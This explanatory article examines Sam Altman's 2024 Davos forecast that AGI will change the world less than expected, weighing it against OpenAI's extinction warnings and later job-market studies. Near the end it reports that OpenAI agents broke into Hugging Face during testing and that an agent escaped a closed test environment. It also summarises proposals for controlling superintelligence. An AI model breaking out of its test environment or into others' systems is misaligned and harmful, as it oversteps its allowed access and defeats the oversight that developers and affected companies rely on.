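# Sam Altman's 2024 Davos forecast that AGI will change the world less than expected

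## What Altman said at Davos, and where he said it

In January 2024 Sam Altman, chief executive of the American company OpenAI, said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) fairly soon. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Altman expected it to change the world and people's jobs "much less than we all think". He was speaking in Davos, the Swiss resort where the World Economic Forum gathers political leaders and heads of large companies each January. The forecast surprised some journalists who covered it, because building AGI is OpenAI's stated goal and because Altman and the company had warned during the previous year that the technology might do severe harm.

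ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, was then a little over a year old and had been the main attraction at the 2023 meeting. By the next meeting, according to The Washington Post's *The Davos Elite Embraced AI in 2023. Now They Fear It* (2024), the excitement came with a clearer view of the risks. This was Altman's first appearance at Davos, and Chan and Keaten (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's board was 'sort of just neglected'*, wrote of "rock star crowds".

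In November 2023, two months before Davos, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications", a phrase that Popular Science's *Sam Altman* quoted in its Davos coverage. He returned as chief executive days later. Although the board's phrase does not mention safety, Axios' *Altman says ChatGPT will have to evolve in "uncomfortable" ways* (2024) traced the dispute to an internal debate over growth and guardrails. Popular Science gave a similar account, but only as some observers' interpretation.

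Most of the old directors left the board. VentureBeat (2024) listed the departures: OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the outside directors Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Adam D'Angelo stayed, joined by Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and Bret Taylor, a former co-head of the software company Salesforce. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, took a non-voting seat. The affair came up in all four of Altman's appearances at Davos between 16 and 18 January.

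### AGI and superintelligence

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work". A system that met this demanding standard could, by definition, do most of what people earn their living by, which makes the forecast about jobs stranger than it first sounds. Other definitions are looser. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, told CNBC at the same meeting that AGI was "a super vaguely defined term". Altman more or less agreed, saying on the Wednesday, "I don't think anybody agrees anymore what AGI means." A year later, in an interview reported in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, he called it "a very sloppy term".

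Superintelligence means AI that is far more capable than people in nearly every field, whereas AGI merely matches them. Some writers set the bar higher, and Fortune (2026) defined it as AI "smarter than all humans combined". Altman does not always distinguish the two. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, from 2025, he described what OpenAI was trying to build as "AGI, superintelligence, whatever it's called these days". At Davos, though, both his forecasts of modest change were about AGI, and neither, as the press quoted it, extends to superintelligence.

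### Tuesday: the Bloomberg conversation

Altman first appeared on 16 January at Bloomberg House, the news company's venue on the fringe of the Forum. Brad Stone of Bloomberg interviewed him alongside Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs. *Key statements from OpenAI at WEF Davos*, a summary by the newsletter Ben's Bites, lists topics including elections, OpenAI's work with the US military, publishers' lawsuits, payment for artists and a rumoured partnership with the designer Jony Ive.

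Altman made the forecast partway through this event. CNBC Africa (2024) reported him as saying that AGI could arrive in the "reasonably close-ish future". It "will change the world much less than we all think", he said, "and it will change jobs much less than we all think." Reuters and Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says We Still Don't Know How Much Energy AI Will Need* (2024) both reported that he also said at this event that AI would need far more energy than people expected and that supplying it would take a breakthrough.

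It is less clear what Stone had asked him. Bloomberg put out a recording, *OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anna Makanju Talk AI Expansion, US Politics*, but the line is familiar from press reports, which give the answer without the question. The missing question matters more than usual because "less than we all think" is a comparison, and its meaning depends on what "we all" were supposed to be thinking. The line would be fairly ordinary reassurance in reply to a question about mass unemployment, but much bolder, and perhaps a bit evasive, in reply to one about human extinction.

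The word "overblown" often accompanies the quotation, but it is not Altman's. CNBC Africa's reporter used it in a paraphrase introducing the line, writing that he considered fears of dramatic disruption "overblown". In the quotation itself, Altman compares the size of the change with people's expectations. He does not say there whether fears of AGI are unreasonable or whether AGI would be safe. A person could expect daily life to go on much as before and still think there is some chance of disaster, so the quotation alone does not show Altman dismissing the danger.

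### Wednesday: Axios and The Economist

The next day Altman sounded optimistic about OpenAI's technology when he spoke to Ina Fried of Axios. He told her that the company's next big model would "be able to do a lot, lot more" than the existing ones, and that AI would "help vastly accelerate the rate of scientific discovery". He thought this would take longer than the coming year but would be "a big, big deal" once it came.

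This is hard to reconcile, at least on a plain reading, with his remark the day before that AGI would change the world less than expected, since much faster science would eventually change the world a great deal. But Altman did not say when science would speed up or tie the acceleration to AGI's arrival, so he may have meant that the change would be small at first and large later. His examples from office work were small. He said, for instance, that a user might soon be able to ask which of the day's emails mattered most and have the AI summarise them.

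Also on 17 January, Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave a joint interview to Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist. Popular Science dates the interview to Tuesday, but The Economist (2024), which ran it, gives Wednesday the 17th.

Altman made his second forecast of modest change here. The Economist's *The Sam and Satya show* (2024) quotes him as saying that the first AGI would set off "a two-week freakout", after which people would "go on with their lives". In VentureBeat's version, the world would freak out for two weeks, after which "humans will go back to do human things". The Economist's wording is more likely to be exact, but both versions mean the same thing. Altman based the forecast on his view that AI improves through a series of better models, without a single leap, and he called progress towards AGI "surprisingly continuous".

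This remark is narrower than Tuesday's. It is about the public's reaction in the weeks after an announcement, and it would hold even if AGI went on to transform the economy over the following twenty years. Retellings tend to merge the two remarks and so read too much into the freakout line. The Economist reported that Altman and Nadella were both convinced AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. Neither would say when AGI might come. GZERO Media's *Different views* quoted another line of Altman's from a joint appearance with Nadella that week, presumably this one: "Contemporaneous accounts of tech revolutions are always wrong."

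Minton Beddoes objected on commercial grounds. Under OpenAI's charter, the board decides when the company has reached AGI, and the AGI clause in its contract with Microsoft excluded anything the board declared to be AGI from Microsoft's commercial rights. An event that the world would supposedly get over in two weeks could therefore upend the industry's most valuable partnership. VentureBeat described Altman's reply as breezy. He said the charter gives the directors a chance to meet and have "a moment to reconsider", and he hoped that OpenAI would go on selling its technology. When she asked whether another board might surprise the two companies, he joked about his own dismissal: "I believe in learning lessons early," he said, "when the stakes are relatively low."

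### Thursday: the Forum panel

Only the last of the four appearances was on the Forum's official programme. On 18 January Altman joined the session "Technology in a Turbulent World", which Fareed Zakaria of CNN moderated. The other panellists were Marc Benioff of Salesforce, Julie Sweet of the consulting firm Accenture, Albert Bourla of the drug company Pfizer, and Jeremy Hunt, then Britain's finance minister.

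Altman spoke mildly about jobs. He said people would have better tools and everyone would work at "a little bit higher of a level of abstraction", deciding what should be done and leaving more of the work to machines. But he conceded that "it does feel different this time", because general-purpose thinking is so close to what people value in themselves.

Zakaria then asked why Elon Musk, and sometimes Bill Gates, were wrong to be so worried. "I don't think they're guaranteed to be wrong," Altman answered. According to the World Economic Forum's published transcript, he said it was easy to imagine AI having "massive effects on the world", and that it "could go very wrong". He thought OpenAI's approach could be made safe, partly because releasing models step by step gives institutions time to adapt. But he doubted that current alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make a model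 act on chosen values, "will scale all the way to much more powerful systems", and said new ones would have to be invented. He added that it was good that people were afraid of the downsides.

This was the gravest thing he said all week, and shorter versions of the session made him sound calmer than he had to the audience in the room. The edited broadcast on CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2024) ten days later kept his warning that "It could go very wrong" but left out the massive effects and his doubt about alignment techniques. The Forum's own write-up, by Whiting (2024) in *Davos 2024*, kept the doubt, under a heading about room for optimism, but omitted that warning.

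Zakaria asked about the boardroom episode last. Altman called it "so ridiculous", as Ziady, in *AI shouldn't make 'life-or-death' decisions, says OpenAI's Sam Altman*, also reported, and admitted that OpenAI had known its board was too small and had neglected the problem. More broadly, he said that "the stakes, the stress, the level of tension" would all go up as the world gets closer to AGI, and that he expected "more strange things". This also fits poorly with his line about a two-week freakout, although that line was about everybody else and here he was talking about the people who build AGI.

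Altman did not make the "much less" forecast or the energy remarks on this panel, though accounts of that week often place them there. The Forum's transcript runs from Zakaria's opening words to his closing thanks, and it contains no forecast that AGI will change the world less than people think and nothing about AI's demand for energy. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, so single words may be wrong, but such software does not usually omit two whole topics. The CNN broadcast and Whiting's summary also lack both remarks.

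The mix-up could have come from how the "much less" line was reported. CNBC Africa correctly credited it to a Bloomberg event but ran it under a photograph of Altman on the Thursday panel, and Popular Science gave the setting only as "a conversation at the World Economic Forum". Placing the line on the panel makes Altman seem to contradict himself in front of one audience, saying both "much less than we all think" and "massive effects on the world" within 45 minutes. He said the first on Tuesday, in answer to a question that the reports do not record, and the second on Thursday, when Zakaria asked him about other people's fears.

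## Whether the forecast contradicted OpenAI's warnings

Several journalists who reported the "much less" line thought Altman had gone back on his own warnings. They had in mind a few texts from February to July 2023 in which he and OpenAI promised enormous benefits from AI but also warned that it might lead to human extinction.

### The warnings of 2023

Altman wrote the first of these, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, in February 2023. He defined AGI as AI "generally smarter than humans" and wrote that it could help people by "turbocharging the global economy" and aiding scientific discovery, but would also bring "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". Critics later quoted a sentence near the end: "A misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause grievous harm to the world." A misaligned system is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Altman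 acknowledged that some people in the field considered the risks of AGI and its successors fictitious. He hoped they were right, but wrote that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential", meaning as if they threatened humanity's survival.

In May 2023 Altman testified before the US Senate. According to DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* (2023), he called for "urgent" regulation. Less than a week later Altman, Brockman and Sutskever published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. Because of "the possibility of existential risk", they wanted the leading developers to coordinate, perhaps by agreeing to limit how much AI's capabilities could grow each year. They also proposed an international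 inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes.

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced the bluntest warning, a one-sentence extinction statement signed by Altman and the heads of other major AI companies. They agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. In July, two OpenAI researchers, Jan Leike and Sutskever, launched a team to work on controlling superintelligence. They wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", and that nobody yet knew how to steer such a system.

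### The critics of January 2024

Popular Science published the harshest of the news reports. It described Altman as "backpedaling away from some of his more cataclysmic claims" and called the change an "about-face", though it admitted that the cause was "not entirely clear". It also complained that neither his old outlook nor his new one rested on data that outsiders could check. That was true, and it is a reason not to put much weight on either.

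Others described a change of tone more than a reversal. VentureBeat found him "noticeably softened" and "far less prophetic", and pointed out that a new board had taken over. Davies's Euronews article, *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls firing saga 'ridiculous' and has a softer tone*, set the Davos remarks beside the "grievous harm" sentence. According to the CNBC report carried by CNBC Africa, Altman had "changed his tune" on AI's dangers since OpenAI came under the "regulatory spotlight" in 2023. That year he had told ABC News that people should be happy the company was "a little bit scared" of its own technology.

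Fortune (2024) instead criticized Altman's conduct, saying he was "racing ahead" to build AGI despite the dangers. That criticism would apply even if all his statements about AGI were consistent.

The technology critic Paris Marx, writing on Disconnect, thought the 2023 message was already contradictory, since it promised that AI would improve everyone's life and warned that it would threaten to kill everyone. Marx regarded the talk of extinction as a fantasy that distracted from present harms, such as discriminatory uses of AI in policing and social services, and helped OpenAI influence regulation in the United States and Europe. By January 2024 the regulatory threat had eased and Altman had defeated his old board, so, Marx wrote, "the scaremongering is not as necessary".

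### Three suggested motives

CNBC's wording suggests that Altman became milder because governments were paying attention, whereas Marx thought he became milder because governments were no longer much of a threat. If both could soften his tone, the softer tone is poor evidence for either explanation. CNBC's explanation also fits the dates poorly, because Altman signed the extinction statement two weeks after he testified, when he was already attracting attention. Marx's explanation fits the dates better, but Marx cites no document or insider to show that Altman planned his warnings around legislation.

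The evidence that the change of directors freed Altman to play down the danger of AGI is again mostly timing. VentureBeat described the old board as "laser-focused" on the dangers of AGI and noted that several directors had ties to effective altruism, a movement that ranks AI catastrophe among the world's most pressing problems. Most of those directors had left two months before Davos. But VentureBeat also mentioned that Davos has an economic focus and that Altman was speaking to businesspeople, which could explain his emphasis. He had also made some of the same points under the previous board, writing in February 2023 that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence" and that a gradual transition was better than a sudden one. And he told the Forum panel the same week that AI "could go very wrong", which would be odd if the new board had freed him to play down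 the danger.

Minton Beddoes's question about the AGI clause pointed to a third possible motive. With Microsoft's rights at stake, Altman had a commercial reason to make AGI's arrival sound unremarkable. He also had a reason to want a low bar for AGI, since an early declaration would release OpenAI from its obligations sooner. The clause gave OpenAI an interest in how people thought about AGI, but it doesn't show that Altman was thinking about the contract on the Tuesday. On the Wednesday, he discussed it only because the interviewer asked.

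The later history of the clause is a partial test of this idea. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, followed it from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a definition of AGI in 2023. OpenAI would have reached AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. That is roughly a thousandth of the world's annual output, so a system could have met the definition and still have changed the world rather little.

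In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* objected that the companies had not published a clear definition of AGI, criteria for the panel or its members' names. The arrangement lasted about six months. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI announced that Microsoft would keep a licence to its models through 2032, and that OpenAI's revenue-share payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both took those words to mean that the clause was no longer in force.

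Altman kept describing AGI's arrival as mild after that. According to Fortune (2026), in July 2026 he saw the transformation beginning while people remained in control and daily life still seemed normal. He no longer had the clause to protect, so protecting it can't fully explain why he talked this way, though it may have been part of the reason in 2024.

### Testing the charge

These motives need explaining only if the statements conflict, and they may not, because a person can expect a mild outcome and still fear a disastrous one.

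Someone can expect AGI to change the world less than people think and still have good reason to sign the extinction statement, just as homeowners insure houses they don't expect to burn down. Suppose this person gives a 90% chance to AGI changing life modestly and a 10% chance to it causing human extinction (these figures are invented, not Altman's). With eight billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 800 million lives. At 1%, the expected loss is still 80 million.

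This means Altman didn't contradict himself about the dangers, but he may still have left something out. He said that AGI "will" change the world much less than expected, without a "probably". If he believed in the 10%, he omitted the part that matters most. He added it two days later, on the Forum panel.

Altman's promises of benefit are harder to reconcile with the forecast. In the illustration, the catastrophe falls in the unlikely 10%, so a forecast of the likely outcome can leave it out. But OpenAI presented the benefits as what would happen if things went well, which puts them in the 90%, where the Davos forecast has modest change. Altman could say that the economy will speed up eventually and that AGI's arrival will merely feel uneventful. But in February 2023 he had written that he expected powerful AI "to make the rate of progress in the world much faster", and that he wanted a gradual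 transition because people would need time to adapt, so he evidently expected large changes.

In the World Economic Forum's transcript of the same panel, Altman calls "massive effects on the world" only "easy to imagine", so the phrase is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it looks. It still conflicts with the tone of Tuesday's forecast, and anyone who heard both could fairly have asked which he expected.

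The forecast conflicts more sharply with Altman's other remarks in the same Bloomberg conversation. Marx reports that in its second half Altman described AI as being on an exponential curve, imagined the cost of cognition falling "by a factor of a thousand or a million", and pictured anyone building a company of "10,000 great virtual employees" who never sleep. "This is going to happen," he said. If anyone could hire ten thousand tireless experts for next to nothing, it is very difficult to see how jobs would change much less than people think. Marx's quotations don't show Altman giving a date for this or tying it to the first AGI, so he may have been thinking of a later period. In that case, he would have made two forecasts about different periods without telling the audience where one ended and the other began.

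### The DealBook reply

In December 2024, eleven months after Davos, Altman himself said that many of the safety concerns OpenAI and others had expressed "actually don't come at the AGI moment". He was speaking to the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin at The New York Times' DealBook Summit, and The Verge's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* quoted his reply. He said AGI would come "sooner than most people in the world think" and would matter much less. It could be built and "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way", with things growing faster. According to Digital Money Box's *Sam Altman Redefines AGI*, he then spoke of a "long continuation" from AGI to superintelligence.

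This is a better defence than the one based on probabilities, because it means the forecast and the warnings were about different machines. It could also be an excuse Altman thought of afterwards, so it matters whether OpenAI had made the same distinction in 2023.

OpenAI's warnings of danger were mostly about superintelligence rather than AGI. Altman and his two co-authors opened their May 2023 post on governance by defining superintelligence as "dramatically more capable than even AGI", and the existential risk they discussed came from superintelligence. Leike and Sutskever explained in a footnote that they had written about superintelligence rather than AGI "to stress a much higher capability level". They planned to build a "roughly human-level" AI researcher and use it to help make superintelligence safe, which makes sense only if human-level AI comes first and people can manage it.

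The February essay distinguishes AGI from superintelligence less clearly. Altman wrote that a superintelligent AGI could cause "grievous harm", but he linked drastic accidents and societal disruption to AGI itself, and the risks he wrote of treating as existential were those of "AGI (and successor systems)". The extinction statement mentions only "AI". Some readers understandably conflated AGI and superintelligence. DailyAI reported on the governance post by saying that superintelligence was "also known as" AGI, although the post's first sentence contradicts this. VentureBeat and Euronews both printed the full sentence about a "superintelligent AGI" but introduced it as a warning about AGI.

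So the reply is fairly convincing about the dangers but less so about the benefits, which The Verge raised. The Verge recalled that less than two years earlier OpenAI had said AGI could "elevate humanity" and "give everyone incredible new capabilities", and wrote that Altman was now "trying to lower expectations". In 2023 he had attributed the worst dangers to superintelligence but many of the greatest benefits to AGI. At DealBook he attributed most of the benefits to superintelligence too.

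The objection is strongest when the forecast is compared with OpenAI's own charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It is hard to explain how a world with such systems "mostly goes on" as before. A weaker definition makes the forecast easy to believe, but it would also let OpenAI announce that it had built AGI without having delivered what it once promised AGI would bring. Altman could keep the demanding definition and argue that even a very capable technology takes a long time to change how people live and work, but he didn't make that argument in the part of his reply that The Verge quoted.

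### OpenAI's statements since

OpenAI has since put the mild forecast and the grave warning in one post, *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). The company recalled that people had talked for decades about AI passing the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to pass for a person, but that after AI passed it, "not much about the world changed". According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks*, OpenAI also warned in the post of catastrophe if developers deployed superintelligence without strong means of aligning and controlling it.

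However, distinguishing AGI from superintelligence reconciles the Davos forecast with the warnings only if a fair amount of time separates the two, and Altman's estimate of that time has been shrinking. He told a summit in India in February 2026 that early forms of superintelligence could emerge within a couple of years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*. In September he told Axios (2026) that models were starting to surpass people at many things, and he compared the situation to "sailing in unknown waters". The same week he called the ability of OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra to invent new things that matter "very AGI-like". If the same model is both AGI-like and partly superhuman, there isn't much time between AGI and superintelligence for a "long continuation" in which life goes on as before.

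Altman still tried not to sound alarmist. He told Axios, "I don't want to go too doomer here," and said things had gone better than people expected. But a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had recently broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. He thought progress on safety would determine how fast releases came from then on.

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. Days earlier, a researcher who had worked at both companies had accused them of "gambling with our lives", as The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*. Altman quickly posted, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", which Gupta (2026) quotes in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*.

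Altman and Brockman made a more definite proposal on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted AI companies to agree on limits to "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They said the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give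 up human control over the future.

In the governance post of May 2023, Altman and Brockman had already suggested capping how fast AI's capabilities grow each year. The new proposal would cap how far AI gets ahead of people, however long that takes. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the 2023 limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Landymore (2026) was harsher in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, writing "If only there was someone who could do something about it" because Altman himself heads a leading AI company.

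## Why AGI might change little, and what has happened to jobs

Altman has never published a full argument for the Davos forecast. He gave parts of one that week and more in later interviews, and other people at Davos supplied some of the rest.

### Reasons to expect a small change

If AI improves in many moderate steps, as Altman thinks it does, people can get used to each step before the next. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, Ben Thompson asked why the world still looked much the same despite AI companies' excited talk. Altman said a few of OpenAI's releases had made the world "melt down", and that two weeks later everyone was asking, "Where's the next version?" He also said AGI had already arrived by many people's definitions, particularly if someone from 2020 were judging the AI of 2025. These remarks support his line about a two-week freakout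 better than his forecast of little change, because people can also get used to very large changes.

Altman's other arguments are about work. On the Forum panel, Zakaria asked him what would be left for people to do once AI could out-analyse them. Altman pointed to chess, which he thought had "never been more popular", according to the World Economic Forum transcript, although commentators had said the game was finished when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Almost nobody, he added, watches two AIs play each other. He also said that when he finishes a book he loves, he wants to know all about the author's life.

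The economist Alex Imas makes a fuller version of this argument. He expects lasting jobs in what he calls the relational sector, where customers pay for the human element, such as nursing, teaching and live performance. The economics blogger Noah Smith discusses the idea in Noahpinion's *AI's big messaging pivot* and is a bit sceptical. He has seen people pay extra for a driverless Waymo taxi to avoid dealing with a human driver, and he suspects that children who grow up with AI tutors will care less about the human touch. Chess is also a favourable example for the argument, since its spectators come to watch people compete. Someone waiting for an insurance payment mostly wants the money, and may not care who or what approved it.

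Altman's example of work at a higher level of abstraction was his own job. He told the panel he was "certainly not a great AI researcher" and that his role was to work out what OpenAI should do and get people to do it. Sweet, who runs Accenture, said her company once employed thousands of people to test computer systems by hand, work that "essentially went away in 2015". Yet Accenture grew from 500,000 employees in 2019 to 740,000 by the time of the panel. Its growth shows that a kind of work can disappear without the employer shrinking, though one consulting firm can't show what would happen to a whole economy.

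This can happen because people buy more of a thing when it gets cheaper. Smith quotes Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, who expects cheap code to lead to far more software, which would create more security risks and more jobs dealing with them. Smith thinks Levie is probably right for now. But if AI became better than people at every task, people could earn a living only from comparative advantage, by doing the work they are least bad at while AI did something more valuable. Smith points out that such work would lose value as data centres multiplied and competed with people for land and energy.

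AGI might also change little because diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and daily life, can be slow. Aidan Gomez of Cohere told CNBC at Davos that even after AGI arrived, companies would probably need "decades" to integrate it fully. Speakers on the Forum panel suggested some reasons for the delay. Altman guessed that self-driving cars would have to be 10 to 100 times safer than human drivers before people accepted them. Sweet recalled that her old law firm adopted email but forbade lawyers to send clients documents by it, because the partners thought attachments were unsafe.

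Altman was still making this point in May 2026. Commonwealth Bank's *We try to think out loud* (2026) quotes him telling the Australian bank's chief executive, Matt Comyn, that OpenAI had "incredibly smart models" but that economic adoption was "still very early". In the same conversation he described companies' uptake of AI coding tools as one of the fastest he had seen, so diffusion isn't slow everywhere. Slow diffusion is nevertheless the best of these arguments, because it could hold even for a system that met OpenAI's demanding definition of AGI. But slow diffusion only delays the change, and Altman did not specify a period in the quoted forecast.

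### Later versions of the forecast

Altman repeated the forecast on the podcast 20VC in November 2024, saying he expected technology to progress extremely fast and society to change surprisingly little. That version is clearer than the Davos one because it separates what AI can do from its effect on society.

Altman told Stratechery's Ben Thompson in March 2025 that his favourite historical comparison for AGI was the transistor, the tiny switch used to build computer chips. He said AGI would be cheap and plentiful and would "diffuse into everything". Thompson had asked whether a website with a billion daily users or the best AI model would be worth more in five years, so Altman was mainly explaining where companies would make money. The comparison gives little support to his forecast about social change. The transistor spread gradually and few people ever think about it, but it made possible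 the computer, the mobile phone and the internet.

Later in the interview, Altman said his instinct was that AI "just seeps through the economy", eating things "little by little and then faster and faster". He assumed that each software engineer would get much more done for a while, and that at some point the world might need fewer of them.

In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, but that in other important ways the decade would probably be wildly different from any before it. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear. By then he had kept little of his Davos forecast of "much less than we all think" except the idea that the change would feel gradual to the people living through it.

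### Levelling off and bottlenecks

People who expect AGI to transform the economy object that the transistor comparison depends on two assumptions. One is that AI will stop improving near human level. If it kept improving, it would soon be much more powerful than a cheap substitute for an office worker. The other is that AGI is a commodity, with one company's version about as good as another's. But human workers differ enormously in ability, and roughly human-level systems could differ just as much.

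Altman argued for neither assumption in the interview. He limited the second, saying that models would become commodities "except the very, very leading edge". This exception makes the first assumption harder to believe, because if customers will pay extra for the most advanced models, that suggests capability is still rising.

Bottlenecks provide a better defence of the forecast, because a few tasks that AI can't do can limit growth even if AI keeps improving at the others. Suppose AI takes over a share *p* of the work needed to make something, and does it instantly and for free. People still have to do the rest, so their output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *p*). If AI does 80% of the work, each person can produce up to five times as much. At 95% the limit is twenty times, and it disappears only at 100%.

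Economists call a similar pattern across the whole economy the Baumol effect. When one product becomes very cheap, people buy only so much more of it and spend the savings on things that have stayed expensive. In rich countries, farming has fallen from about half of economic output to a few per cent, even though machines have made farmers far more productive. If AI made software and legal advice almost free but did little for house building or nursing, those two would take up a larger share of people's spending, and their slow progress would hold back overall growth.

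This is an argument against an overnight explosion, but it doesn't by itself make the change small. A fivefold rise in output over twenty years means growth of about 8% a year, several times the usual rate in rich countries. Over fifty years, it means a little over 3% a year, which is closer to normal. So the forecast depends on bottlenecks, on Gomez's decades of slow adoption, and on AI remaining unable to do some important part of the work. OpenAI's charter allows for that last condition, because it requires AGI to outperform people only at "most" economically valuable work, though there would probably be little work that a superintelligence couldn't do.

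### Less than what?

Altman presumably meant that AGI will change the world less than most people expect, or perhaps less than people imagine before they consider how slowly offices work. His phrase "we all" can't be taken literally because it includes him, and he can't expect less change than he himself expects.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) had estimated two days earlier that AI would affect almost 40% of jobs around the world. The IMF counted both jobs in which AI would help the worker and jobs it might replace.

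If using AI at work counts as being affected, the United States may already be past 40%. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites research putting adoption among American workers at close to 50%. Nowhere near 40% of jobs have disappeared, however. Altman's forecast therefore looks poor if judged by AI use but excellent if judged by job losses, and he did not specify either measure.

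### The job figures

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, economists at Stanford University, have produced the most detailed evidence on American jobs. They used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a large language model could do or help with, then compared the groups' employment since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

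They found no widespread job losses. Employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it rose by about 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 of them in each set of occupations in 2022, there were now 89 in the exposed jobs and 110 in the rest. 89 is 19% less than 110, which is the gap in the paper's headline finding. Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, so it does not mean that a fifth of those in exposed jobs were laid off.

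In a summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report that the gap was 15% in the data to July 2025 and has grown since. Some details suggest that AI is a cause. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it to assist with the work. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which counts against the theory that expensive borrowing caused it.

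But the three economists call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence between exposed and unexposed jobs began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample, which overrepresents big firms, than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026) criticized an earlier version of the study in January. They accepted that young workers in these occupations were struggling but thought blaming AI was a flawed diagnosis.

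Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found a similar pattern in France in *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France, the central bank, on 8 October 2026. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The shortfall is 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*.

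Bergeaud and colleagues found that fewer contracts were ending too, so firms could hire less without shrinking. Total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. People looking for a first permanent job are worse off, because existing employees are staying put and leaving fewer vacancies.

Canada's figures are the hardest to reconcile with the view that AI is to blame for weak hiring. Statistics Canada examined labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 and found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased the rate at which people left jobs. CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) reported the agency's hiring rates for workers aged 15 to 29, comparing the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026. The rate fell from 4% to 3.3%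 in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could more easily replace people. If AI were the main cause, the rate should have fallen more in the second group.

Hiring in coding-intensive jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%. Tahsin Mehdi, one of the study's authors, noted that it had risen above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and that firms may have hired too many people during the pandemic. He also listed American tariffs and changes in immigration among the other factors.

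The Canadian and American results conflict less than they appear to, because Statistics Canada measured hiring, whereas the Stanford economists' 19% refers to the number of people employed. Statistics Canada's group of young workers also ran from 15 to 29, so including teenagers in shops and restaurants could hide weaker hiring among new graduates. The studies broadly agree that there has been no clear effect on total employment, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites national studies from Denmark and the United States that found the same. It also cites narrower losses on one online freelance platform, where writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% four months after ChatGPT's release.

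Altman's forecast that jobs would change less than people thought therefore looks reasonable so far for most workers, but less so for people in their early twenties who want to be programmers or customer service agents.

### "Delighted to be wrong"

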